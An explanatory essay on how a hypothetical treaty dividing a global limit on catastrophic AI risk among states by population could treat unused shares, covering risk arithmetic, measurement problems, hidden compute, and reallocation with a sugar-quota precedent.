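# Retiring, reallocating or banking unused national AI risk allowances

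## National shares of a global AI risk limit, and why many would go unused

A national AI risk allowance is a hypothetical permit for a state to create one unit of catastrophic AI risk in a given year. Under a treaty, states would agree on a global limit, which is the total risk of an AI catastrophe the world may run in a year or a longer period. They would then issue that many allowances and divide them among themselves in proportion to population.

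Most states build no frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), so most would end the year with unused allowances. How much risk the world then runs depends on what the treaty does with them. They can lapse, so that nobody else may use them. The regime can take them back and give or sell them to other states, which is called reallocation, or "use it or lose it". Holders can save them for later years (banking) or cancel them permanently (retirement). Under automatic cancellation, a rule cancels them without anybody's decision, for example once the saved stock passes a set size.

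No global regime allocates AI risk allowances to countries. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the team behind a 2026 plan for slowing AI down, treats the absence of "a central planner with authority to regulate AI worldwide" as a constraint that any plan has to work within. Evidence about unused allowances therefore comes from other quota systems, mainly carbon markets.

### How small risks add up

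A risk budget caps the probability of a defined catastrophe over a defined period. A budget for "an AI accident or attack that kills at least a million people" differs from one for human extinction, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year is far looser than 1 in 1,000 per century.

The arithmetic starts from the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur at a given moment, given that none has occurred yet. Over a very short interval dt, a hazard of h gives a chance of h·dt that the catastrophe happens and 1 − h·dt that it doesn't. To get through a year the world has to get through every interval in turn, so the chances of survival multiply. Their product is e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the whole period and over every project that contributes to it. The probability of a catastrophe is whatever remains:

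P = 1 − e^(−H)

Suppose one allowance is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, so that using it adds 0.00001 to H. A limit of 100 allowances a year gives H = 0.001 and P = 0.09995%, almost the same as the 0.1% from simple addition. The two figures differ noticeably only when the total is large. If the limit stays at 100 a year for a century, H reaches 0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If it is 1,000 a year for a century, H reaches 1 and the probability is about 63%.

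Hazards also add across borders, and P depends only on their sum. Allowances are therefore interchangeable, so moving one from Brazil to the United States does not change the permitted risk. All of this assumes that someone can quantify each project's hazard, which is hard even for a single model.

### Equal shares per person

Climate negotiators have long argued over whether every person has an equal claim on the atmosphere. Applied to AI risk, the same principle gives state i the share

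sᵢ = L × nᵢ / N

where L is the global limit, nᵢ the state's population and N the world's. With 100 allowances and 8 billion people, there is one allowance for every 80 million people. A state of 400 million gets 5 and a state of 1.44 billion gets 18. Most of the world's states have fewer than 80 million inhabitants and would hold a fraction of one allowance, so a real treaty would need a smaller unit. It would also need a date for the headcount, since fast-growing countries do better under a yearly recount than under a fixed base year.

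The case for the formula is that an AI catastrophe could fall on anyone, so everyone should have an equal say in whether to risk it. But the formula does not account for who builds AI, and AI development is spread very unevenly across countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the United States controls approximately 75% of global AI compute capacity, the computing power used to train and run models. The country has roughly 4% of the world's people. The same paper puts 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China.

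Most other countries cannot afford to compete with the leading AI companies. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that doing so takes tens of billions of dollars in chips, plus several billion a year just to answer users' queries. In *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander goes further, claiming that no country besides the US and China "really has the ability to do much with AI".

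*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the developers that agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, including Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Compute is also an imperfect measure of risk, because a small developer with poor safeguards could create more risk than a large, careful one. Still, the correction would have to be very large to bring a state with 75% of the compute down to 4% of the risk. Under equal per-capita shares, the leading AI states would run short almost at once, and a large majority of humanity would live in states with allowances left over.

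### The nearest proposals

Nobody has published a full scheme of this kind, but several people have proposed parts of one.

Campos and colleagues, who work at or with SaferAI, want every developer to operate under a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. One of their examples is "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for what the model can do, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that capability. The tolerance and the capability threshold together determine the minimum standard for the safeguards.

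The risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues propose amounts to a risk budget for one company. They define it as the total risk that society will accept, and they would like regulators to set it. Because no regulator does so yet, they ask each developer to set and publish its own. These separate limits don't cap the global risk, though. Ten developers that each stay just under a 1 in 10,000 risk a year may together create a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000, and an eleventh would add its own 1 in 10,000.

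The aviation standard they use as a model for a regulator's number has the same gap. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 plane-years. Because this limit is a rate, twice as much flying permits twice as many failures, and an airline that grounds its fleet leaves no unused allowance for its competitors. Shares can go unused only if someone sets a total and divides it.

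Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, does fix a total. A regulator uses compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and caps the compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers obtain tradable permits in units of compute. An independent evaluation gives each developer a risk multiplier, so a run of 100 units would need 50 permits at a multiplier of 0.5 and 200 at a multiplier of 2. Random audits and escalating penalties enforce the rule, and auction revenue could pay for auditing capacity in poorer countries.

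The multiplier makes this scheme the most similar to a risk allowance. It means the cap limits compute weighted by judged danger, so the world's actual training compute can exceed the headline figure if most developers earn multipliers below 1. However, companies hold the permits, and Christoph gives no rule for permits still unused when the period ends. He acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split up their workloads to stay below the threshold.

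Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save leftover "AI Allowances" for future years or sell them. The proposal sets no expiry date or limit on the savings, but it covers only inference, the running of finished models for users, because they think a cap on all computation would harm research. Each allowance is a quantity of electrical power. They aim to lower emissions and give small firms a better chance.

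The total number of allowances can also change. Each company's allowances equal its output (the number of computations it performs) times an efficiency benchmark times an adjustment factor, so a company that computes more qualifies for more allowances unless the regulator tightens the benchmark to compensate. Under equal per-capita shares, by contrast, the total is fixed and the heaviest users get no more per inhabitant than anyone else.

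*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, is the only one of these proposals that sets limits for countries. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, in which countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and agree "to cap their total robot and compute production". Within each cap, permits to build go to the highest bidder, holders may trade them freely, and the state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Production may grow fourfold a year according to the scenario's text, but only twofold according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

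Plan A's national caps limit how fast production may grow rather than dividing a fixed total by population. The robot caps would be hard to negotiate, since a per-capita rule would reduce China's lead over the US, while the US would object to caps based on the number of robots each country already has. The caps also apply to machines, not to the danger the machines create. Growiec and colleagues analyse the permits as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. In Alexander's summary, countries outside the US and China take part as near-observers who get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. They would collect benefits but have no large stock of unused permits to dispose of. If a per-capita treaty charged a data centre's risk to the country that hosts it, hosting would reduce that country's unused share.

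Some treaty drafts avoid the question of unused allowances by forbidding anyone to carry out a training run above a fixed amount of computation. This limit applies to each run and isn't divided into national shares, so a country that trains nothing has no unused share for the treaty to deal with. But a per-run threshold doesn't limit the number of runs below it, so it doesn't cap the world's total risk.

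### Where an allowance can end up

Whatever the rule, the books have to balance. If nobody uses more than they hold and nobody begins with savings, then over any period

allowances used = issued − lapsed − cancelled − still saved

Reallocation has no separate term because moving an allowance from one state to another changes neither side of the equation. Retirement and automatic cancellation both count as "cancelled". A banked allowance counts as "still saved" until someone uses it, and then as used.

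This accounting gives the realised risk (the risk the world actually runs, rather than the risk the limit permits) only if every project hands in allowances equal to the hazard it creates. It still shows that holding back lowers the world's total only if a state's unused allowances lapse or are cancelled or saved. If another state uses them, the restraint just moves the risk elsewhere.

People who study emissions trading call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. It occurs only when participants can transfer allowances and the limit is binding, meaning below what they would otherwise use. If the limit is above that level, it is slack, and one state's restraint does reduce the total because no other state would use the spare allowances.

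The price of a permit is a fair guide to whether a limit binds. Christoph recounts that when the EU launched its carbon market in 2005, regulators over-allocated permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and covered emissions are now roughly 47% lower. Christoph credits the market for this fall, but he doesn't separate the cap's effect from that of other changes in European industry. In the 2032 that Plan A imagines, the limit binds hard, and a permit to build one robot costs around $200,000.

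Bornstein and Bedi's model allows a closer look at the mechanism. A company chooses x, the number of computations it performs, and y, the number of permitted computations it sells. A negative y is a purchase. It maximises

−x^(−k) − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F

The term x^(−k) is the model's error, which shrinks as computation x increases. Each computation costs a, the right to perform one sells for b, and F is the company's allocation. As long as b is above zero, the company uses x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) and sells the remaining F − x*, so none of its allocation goes unused. Because x* doesn't depend on F, a bigger allocation makes the company richer without changing how much it computes.

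Bornstein and Bedi take the result as proof that their scheme reduces computation, because without it the company would use (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), which is larger. That follows for a given positive price, but they set the price from outside the market. In a closed market every sale needs a buyer, so sales and purchases cancel out and total use equals the total allocation (leaving aside any saving of allowances and differences in efficiency between companies). This is the waterbed effect, and it means that any reduction comes from the size of the total allocation rather than from trading. If the companies together want less than the total, the price b falls to zero, the formula returns to (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), and the cap has no effect.

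How much of the limit goes unused depends partly on the rule for unused shares. A country that can sell its share for a substantial sum will rarely leave it unused while the limit binds.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the world issues 100 allowances a year for three years, and each allowance permits a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Players A, B, C and D hold them in proportion to population, with shares loosely based on those of the United States, China, India and the rest of the world. A and B are the AI powers, and C has a large population but little frontier AI.

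| State | Share per year | Wants, year 1 | Wants, year 2 | Wants, year 3 | Uses per year if unused shares lapse | Lapses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 17 | 0 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| D | 60 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 57 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 105 | 205 | 27 | 73 |

The example assumes that the number of allowances A and B want doubles every year, so that it can show a limit that starts out slack and becomes binding. If risk rose in step with compute, yearly doubling would be fairly slow, since Growiec and colleagues cite a doubling time of six months for the computing power that goes into frontier models. Nobody knows whether it does, and better safeguards could level off the risk or even reduce it. In year 1 the four want 55 allowances in total, so the limit of 100 does not bind. In year 2 they want 105 and it just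 binds. In year 3 they want 205, more than twice the number available.

Under the lapse rule, each state uses the smaller of its share and the amount it wants. A is limited to 5 allowances a year and B to 17, while C and D use 2 and 3. Together they use 27 a year, or 81 of the 300 issued over three years. The other 219 lapse, and none are cancelled or saved. The full 300 would have permitted a 0.30% chance of catastrophe over the three years, but the 81 used give a chance of 0.081%, or about 1 in 1,235.

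The small shares of A and B, together with the ban on transferring allowances to them, keep the risk down. The global limit contributes very little to this result. A wants 120 allowances in a year but gets 5, while 73 expire elsewhere. C and D lose nothing when those 73 expire, because they never wanted them. Climate negotiators call this kind of surplus, which a country gets without any effort, "hot air".

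Suppose C gives up its last two allowances' worth of AI activity in year 3. If unused shares lapse, the world's total falls from 27 to 25. If they can be transferred freely to other states, A and B take the two at once and the total stays at 100. The same cut in year 1, when the limit is slack, lowers the total from 55 to 53 even with free transfers.

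## Measuring how much of its share a state has used

The worked example assumes that state C uses 2 of its 18 allowances. A real treaty would need a registry to work that number out. The registry would choose a unit, estimate how many units each developer or AI system used, assign the result to a state, subtract it from the state's share and check that the state had left nothing out. None of these steps is easy except the subtraction.

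### Three possible units

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared three things a regulator could measure. The first is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. It is easy to count and forecast, but they call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk". The second is the model's capabilities, which are a better proxy but harder to test. The third is risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. This is what matters to society, but they consider estimates of it "still highly unreliable".

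Capabilities won't work as a unit of account because they can't be added across models. If two models each pass 60% of a set of hacking tests, the 120% total is meaningless. The remaining options are estimated probability, raw compute, and compute multiplied by a safety score, as in Christoph's permits.

The choice can reverse the answer. Take two states with 20 allowances each. State X has a large, careful developer that uses 30 units of compute and has a risk multiplier of 0.5. State Y has a small, careless one that uses 10 units and has a multiplier of 3. Evaluators' best guess at the yearly chance of catastrophe is 12 in 100,000 for X and 25 in 100,000 for Y, and they could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. (All of these numbers are invented.)

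| What one allowance permits | X uses | X has left | Y uses | Y has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of compute | 30 | nothing, 10 over | 10 | 10 |
| 1 unit of compute × multiplier | 15 | 5 | 30 | nothing, 10 over |
| A 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe | 12 (1.2 to 120) | 8 (from 18.8 left to 100 over) | 25 (2.5 to 250) | nothing, 5 over (from 17.5 left to 230 over) |

Measured by raw compute, Y has allowances to spare and X has broken the treaty, but weighted compute gives the opposite result. Only the last row measures what the treaty limits, and it can't be used to show that either state has any allowances left.

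Measuring raw compute also requires decisions that the table does not show. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that a compute limit can apply to the total number of calculations or to processing speed. A state with a large idle data centre has an unused share if the limit is on total calculations, but has used its share if the limit is on speed, because it owns the chips. Another decision is where counting starts. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify thresholds, and the training compute above which they would ban a run ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. If the registry ignored runs below such a threshold, a state could do runs just under it without using any of its share.

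Any such line would also go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a system's risks come increasingly from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, not just from the model.

Weighted compute looks like the most workable of the three, because an evaluator only has to judge, say, that one developer is about twice as dangerous as another. If every multiplier is too low by the same factor, the states' relative use is still correct. But nobody can then say what probability of catastrophe the global limit represents, so the world could stay within its limit and still run ten times the risk it agreed to.

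### How good the risk estimates are

Because the risk estimates were so poor, Koessler and colleagues recommended using them indirectly. As in the scheme of Campos and colleagues, an acceptable level of risk would help set the capability thresholds, and companies would then base their decisions mainly on capabilities. Koessler and colleagues were open to relying on risk estimates more directly if the estimates improved.

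Since then the methods have improved more than the supply of numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a concrete scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company with AI-written malware. They split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step works and the damage if the whole chain succeeds. They first estimate what each of these would be without AI. Experts then judge how far a model with a given benchmark score would shift them, giving a most likely value and a range. A computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of outcomes. The result is a claim of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages".

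That is the right kind of output for a risk registry, but the team has done extensive testing only on cyberattacks, with harm measured in dollars. The team calls quantitative modelling of AI risk "still in its infancy" and says there is little data on actual harm to check the models against. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reach a similar view of the whole field. Loss of control is especially hard to quantify, since there is no relevant history to learn from. They add that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers may express a risk as a range of percentages or simply as "moderate" or "critical".

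Developers mostly work with categories of this kind, which a registry can't subtract from a balance of 18 allowances. OpenAI's framework, for example, has "high" and "critical" levels of capability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with ones tied to risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft US bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would let the government block a release that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The article mentions no figure for how likely that harm must be.

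Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are very large compared with the budget in the worked example. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if things carry on as they are. A 10% chance over five years comes to about 2,100 allowances a year from one kind of risk, while the example issues 100 a year for the whole world. The estimates are high partly because the experts counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and the figures for a treaty about human extinction would be smaller.

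The disagreement between estimates is as much of a problem as their size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing through an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists. Gan runs the model with a 75% chance of catastrophe, the AI Futures Project's figure, and with a 25% chance, adapted from a group of forecasters, and presents both as illustrations, not measurements. They convert to about 139,000 and 29,000 allowances. A registry working with inputs like these could not tell whether C had 16 allowances left over.

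The main difficulty, though, is measuring use by A and B. If C has hardly any AI, its risk is small whatever the method. Under the lapse rule, A and B use 22 allowances a year between them. If the true figure were ten times higher, the world would be using 225 allowances against a limit of 100, while the registry still showed 73 unused. The world's surplus is therefore only as certain as the estimates for A and B, even though neither has a surplus of its own.

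A cautious registry could count each state's use at the top of its range. With a factor of ten, C's use rises from 2 to 20 and its surplus disappears, while D's rises from 3 to 30 and its surplus falls from 57 to 30. The EU code's required safety margin for uncertainty is a partial precedent, although Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

The errors are likely to overstate the surplus, for two reasons. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on frontier risk analysis, argues that many AI catastrophes are "not only unobserved but unanticipated", and estimates leave out scenarios that nobody has imagined. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk limits give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. States would have a similar incentive if they could sell unused allowances, because a lower estimate would leave them more to sell.

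Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of environmental alarmism, calls for closer scrutiny of the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. Murray and colleagues make a reasonable case for numerical estimates, which is that they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't come, researchers can correct the model, whereas a prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. For rare catastrophes, however, the evidence needed to correct a model would build up very slowly, or come from a single catastrophe that it was too late to prevent.

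### Marginal and absolute risk

Frontier companies increasingly assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, rather than absolute risk, the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of baseline: what humans can do, the state of the world at an earlier date (such as the models available in 2023), the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Meta, for instance, sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

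Measuring only the risk a model adds beyond other available models is often sensible for a company deciding whether to release it, but it makes no sense for a registry. Two companies might have equally dangerous models, either of which would add 5 allowances' worth of risk to a world without AI. Attackers need only one of them, so the two together also add 5. If each company uses the other's model as its baseline, both report zero, and the registry records 5 allowances as unused even though the models have used them.

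If both companies instead measure against a world without AI, each reports 5 and the registry records 10, double the correct total. Charging each release only for the risk it adds gets the total right, with the first company charged 5 and the second charged nothing. But then the full 5 counts against the first state's share, and the second state has an unused share because its company released later.

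The second model may not be harmless either. Williams and colleagues note that accidents are likely to increase with the number of users, and that people can combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either could alone. They also worry about a "boiling frog" effect, in which each small increase in risk looks acceptable compared with the last and nobody adds up the total.

A fixed baseline of no AI at all, which Murray and colleagues start from, seems the best option. It overstates the risk a state has used when models are substitutes for each other, but every state's figure means the same thing. For loss of control, the marginal and absolute figures are equal because a world without AI has no such risk.

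### Risks with a common cause

The same overlap appears when a single cause can make several developers fail at once. The chance that at least one of two developers causes a catastrophe is

P(1 or 2) = P(1) + P(2) − P(both)

If two developers each have a 0.1% chance of failure and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.0001% and the chance that at least one fails is 0.1999%, or about 0.2%. If they would always fail together, as could happen if both relied on the same flawed safety test or copied the same vulnerable code, the chance that at least one fails is 0.1%. A registry that adds up individual estimates would charge each developer 100 allowances, 200 in all, in both cases.

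Overcounting a state's risk errs on the side of caution, but it can increase the actual risk when allowances are reallocated. Suppose developers 1 and 2 each use 100 allowances and their failures coincide completely, so that together they create a risk of 0.1%. If developer 2 shuts down, the registry lists 100 unused allowances, but the risk is still 0.1%. If the regime then gives those allowances to developer 3, whose failures are unrelated to developer 1's, the risk rises to about 0.2%. The actual risk has doubled, although the registry lists 200 allowances in use both before the shutdown and after the reallocation. Allowances are therefore interchangeable only if the risks they cover overlap with other developers' risks to the same degree.

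No one knows how much developers' risks overlap. Gan models two possibilities. In one, the industry's total risk at a given pace of research doesn't depend on the number of companies. In the other, each company adds a fixed risk of its own, and total risk rises as companies join, even where each one slows down. Even a single developer's total is uncertain, because Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks are used to assess one risk at a time and usually include no method for combining them.

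### Charging the risk to a state

An American company might train a model in Brazil and sell access to someone in a third country, who uses it to attack a fourth. Murray and colleagues' formula multiplies attackers, attempts, success rates and damage, and each of those can belong to a different country. A treaty therefore has to choose one country's allowance to count the risk against.

The risk from an AI system could count against the share of the developer's home state. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that domestic regulation should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, and the same reasoning would apply between states. The arrangement in Plan A would also carry over. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country under that plan regulates its own companies, and everyone else can verify what it does.

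The treaty could instead charge the state where the computers are. In the worked example, A's developers want far more than A's 5 allowances, and C has 16 it doesn't need. A's developers could use up C's share by building their data centres there, without any allowance changing hands. With enough hosting in C and D, developers would use all 73 spare allowances this way by year 3, and a treaty that forbids transfers would end up with the same total risk as one that allows them.

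Ownership is also easier to trace than location, at least from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The facilities Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the chips, although it was looking for large sites and a thorough search would find more. Ownership doesn't always show who is using the chips, because a cloud company can rent them to a developer based elsewhere. Establishing who was running what under a treaty would require the cloud companies' records.

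### Proving that nothing happened

A state that claims an unused share is claiming that it had no AI activity beyond what it declared, but undeclared activity looks the same as no activity.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking of compute limits into three jobs: monitoring known chips, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain possible. Inspectors can monitor declared sites with cameras, power measurements and checks on the chips themselves, and can switch a site off if doubt remains. New chips are traceable because so few firms make them. Hidden chips get harder to find as the facilities that house them get smaller.

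Computing capacity is measured here in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. In a test, a program that picks out data centres from satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Electricity records don't help much with small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

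That assumes no one is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with active concealment, even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's more optimistic summary of Plan A, about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. The remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is still about 200,000, which might be too few to win a race but enough to invalidate a claim of non-use. Nobody has worked out how many allowances a hidden cluster of that size would represent.

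The damage from hidden use depends on what happens to the share that appears unused. Suppose C declares 2 allowances and secretly uses another 10. If unused shares lapse, total world use is 37 instead of 27, well within the limit of 100. If the regime gives C's apparent surplus to A in year 3, when A and B will take everything on offer, total use reaches 110, because A and C have both used the same 10 allowances.

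### Incapacity and restraint

Even a perfectly measured unused share doesn't reveal why the state left it unused. Let s be the state's share, u what it used and w what it would have used without holding back. Then

s − u = (s − w) + (w − u)

The first bracket is surplus without effort. The second is restraint, the only part that reduces the world's risk. State C has a share of 18 allowances and uses 2. If it never wanted to use more than 2, all 16 unused allowances are surplus without effort. If it had the chips and the plans to use 12 and chose not to, 6 are surplus and 10 are restraint. The registry shows 16 unused allowances in both cases.

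Nobody observes w, so a state that earned credit for restraint would be tempted to announce data centres it never meant to build and then cancel them. Hardware is better evidence than plans. Under one of the treaty drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, inspectors power down chips when they can't otherwise be sure of them, then keep checking that they stay off. A state with 50,000 chips switched off under inspection has shown that it could have used them and didn't, which a state with no chips cannot show.

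How much of its allowance a state would have used also depends on what other states do. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies cuts its research from 50% of its compute to almost nothing, its two rivals voluntarily cut theirs to 35% because they face less competition. If the companies were in different countries, part of the effect of the first country's restraint would appear as unused allowances in the other two.

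In the worked example, where w is known, A and B do all the cutting back in year 1. They wanted 50 allowances and used 22, yet neither has any unused share.

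## Taking back unused shares and giving them to other states

Under the lapse rule, state A runs out of allowances every year while 73 expire in C and D. A reallocation rule would take those 73 back and let A and B use them. C and D would still choose how much AI activity to have, but they could no longer leave the rest of their share unused.

### How a recall would work

The regime first needs a way to identify unused allowances. It can ask every state early in the year how much it expects to use, or wait and check what each state actually used. Forecasts depend on honest answers, but they come early enough for the regime to make a temporary recall, taking back this year's allowances and leaving next year's alone. Records of actual use are better evidence, to the extent that anyone can verify them, but a yearly record is complete only after the year's allowances have expired. By then the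 regime has little left to take except the state's right to future allowances, which the state would lose permanently.

The regime also has to pick a deadline for recalling unused allowances. If it recalls them in January, a state whose plans change in June has none left. If it recalls them in November, the states that receive them have only a few weeks to use them, which is too short for a large training run.

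Recalled allowances go into a common pool, and the regime needs a rule for distributing them. In year 3 of the worked example, C returns 16 allowances and D returns 57, making a pool of 73. A wants 115 more than its own share and B wants 63 more, so the pool is far too small to meet both requests.

| Rule for the pool | A receives | B receives | A uses in all | B uses in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
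| In proportion to population | 16.6 | 56.4 | 21.6 | 73.4 |
| In proportion to unmet need | 47.2 | 25.8 | 52.2 | 42.8 |

Sharing the pool by population favours B, which has more than three times as many people as A. Sharing by need favours A and rewards exaggeration. If A claimed to want 300 allowances instead of 120, it would get about 60 from the pool. An auction would make exaggeration expensive and raise money that the regime could pass on to C and D. With only two serious bidders, though, A and B could agree to split the pool and pay very little for it.

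The choice of rule affects only who runs the risk, because in every case A and B together use 95 allowances and the world uses 100.

In year 1 the limit does not bind. A and B together want only 28 allowances more than their shares, so 45 stay in the pool and the world uses 55. In years 2 and 3 they take all the allowances in the pool. Once the limit binds in this way, the waterbed effect keeps the realised risk at the limit. The three-year total is 55 + 100 + 100 = 255, compared with 81 if unused allowances lapse, and the chance of a catastrophe over the three years is about 1 in 393 instead of about 1 in 1,235.

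A and B gain from this, since their companies can do more and their citizens get the results sooner. C and D have 78% of the population, so they would bear about 78% of the harm from a global catastrophe. They gain only if enough of the benefits of AI reach them or somebody pays them for the allowances.

Under temporary recall, C at least gets its 18 allowances back every year. If it permanently loses the 16 it doesn't use, it keeps only 2, and the equal allocation per person ends after one year. If C later wants an AI industry, it has to get allowances from the states that received them from the pool.

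### Sugar quotas: a temporary recall between states

The closest precedent is the American quota on sugar imports, because states hold the shares. The United States has promised the World Trade Organization (WTO) to let in at least 1,117,195 tonnes of raw cane sugar a year at a low tariff. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) divides the quota among the exporting countries. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) set the quota at the minimum again for the year beginning in October 2026 (USTR 2026).

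*Sugar Program* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the United States reallocates unused sugar import quotas. The US Trade Representative (USTR) divides the quota among 40 countries based on their shares of US sugar imports between 1975 and 1981. Every year officials ask the 40 countries whether they will fill their quotas, and ask those that won't to surrender the unused part. When the US Department of Agriculture requests it, USTR divides the unused amounts among the other countries in proportion to their historical shares and their ability to supply more. The next year every country starts with its usual share.

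For the 2024 quota year, USTR (2023) reallocated 223,740 tonnes of the US sugar quota, a fifth of the total, to 22 countries. The amounts ranged from 2,901 tonnes for Bolivia to 52,581 for Brazil. Although USTR did this in November, less than two months into the quota year, the quota still didn't fill. In March, *U.S. Sugar Monthly Import and Re-Exports* (Diaby and Janis, 2024) reported a projected shortfall of 91,776 short tons, or about 83,000 tonnes. By mid-July, imports had reached 72% of the quota, which then stood at 1,242,195 tonnes, and the American Sugar Alliance (2024), which represents US sugar producers, counted 40,000 tonnes as a shortfall.

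Shortfalls like these are normal. GAO found that imports had fallen short of the quota every year since 1996. From 2006 to 2022 they were 13% below it on average, even after all the reallocations. One cause is timing. Officials reallocated quota in 11 of the years between 2010 and 2022, and in five of those they announced it in June or later. Some exporting countries told GAO that by then it was difficult or impossible to arrange another shipment. Another cause is that seven of the 40 countries have shipped no raw sugar under the quota in 15 years, and they typically don't answer the survey. (One of the seven is Mexico, which exports under a separate agreement.)

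Whether reallocating sugar quota raises total imports depends on the month. According to USDA, reallocating quota before March leaves the total supply of raw sugar unchanged, because a matching cut in Mexico's export limit offsets it. Reallocations after April do add to supply, but exporters struggle to use them.

Congress tried to speed up the process in 2025. The amended law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Administration of Tariff Rate Quotas*, requires USDA to reallocate any forecast shortfall "as soon as practicable" and any further shortfall in raw sugar by 1 March. A month after the 2026 deadline, Agri-Pulse (2026) reported that officials had not reallocated anything. A person familiar with the process said officials already knew which countries could supply more and were waiting for political approval. A USDA spokesperson asked why the administration would "bring in more foreign sugar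 to compete against domestic production".

The delay costs importers money, because the tariff on raw sugar is about 34 cents a kilogram outside the quota and about 1.5 cents inside it. *Sugar and Sweeteners Outlook* (Abadam and Huang, 2026) estimates that 1.087 million short tons of raw sugar will enter under the quota in 2025/26, compared with a WTO minimum of about 1.23 million. It expects another 428,000 short tons to enter at the high tariff, partly because importers rushed to beat new tariffs in July. Buyers wanted more sugar, but some of the low-tariff quota still went unused because no official reallocated it.

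An AI regime could stall in the same way if the officials running the pool had reasons to keep it closed. If the regime fell 13% short, the world would use about 87 allowances in year 3 instead of 100. The gap would probably be smaller, though, because allowances are entries in a registry and A and B could use many of them by running more copies of models they already have. A sugar exporter has to grow the cane, mill it and find a ship.

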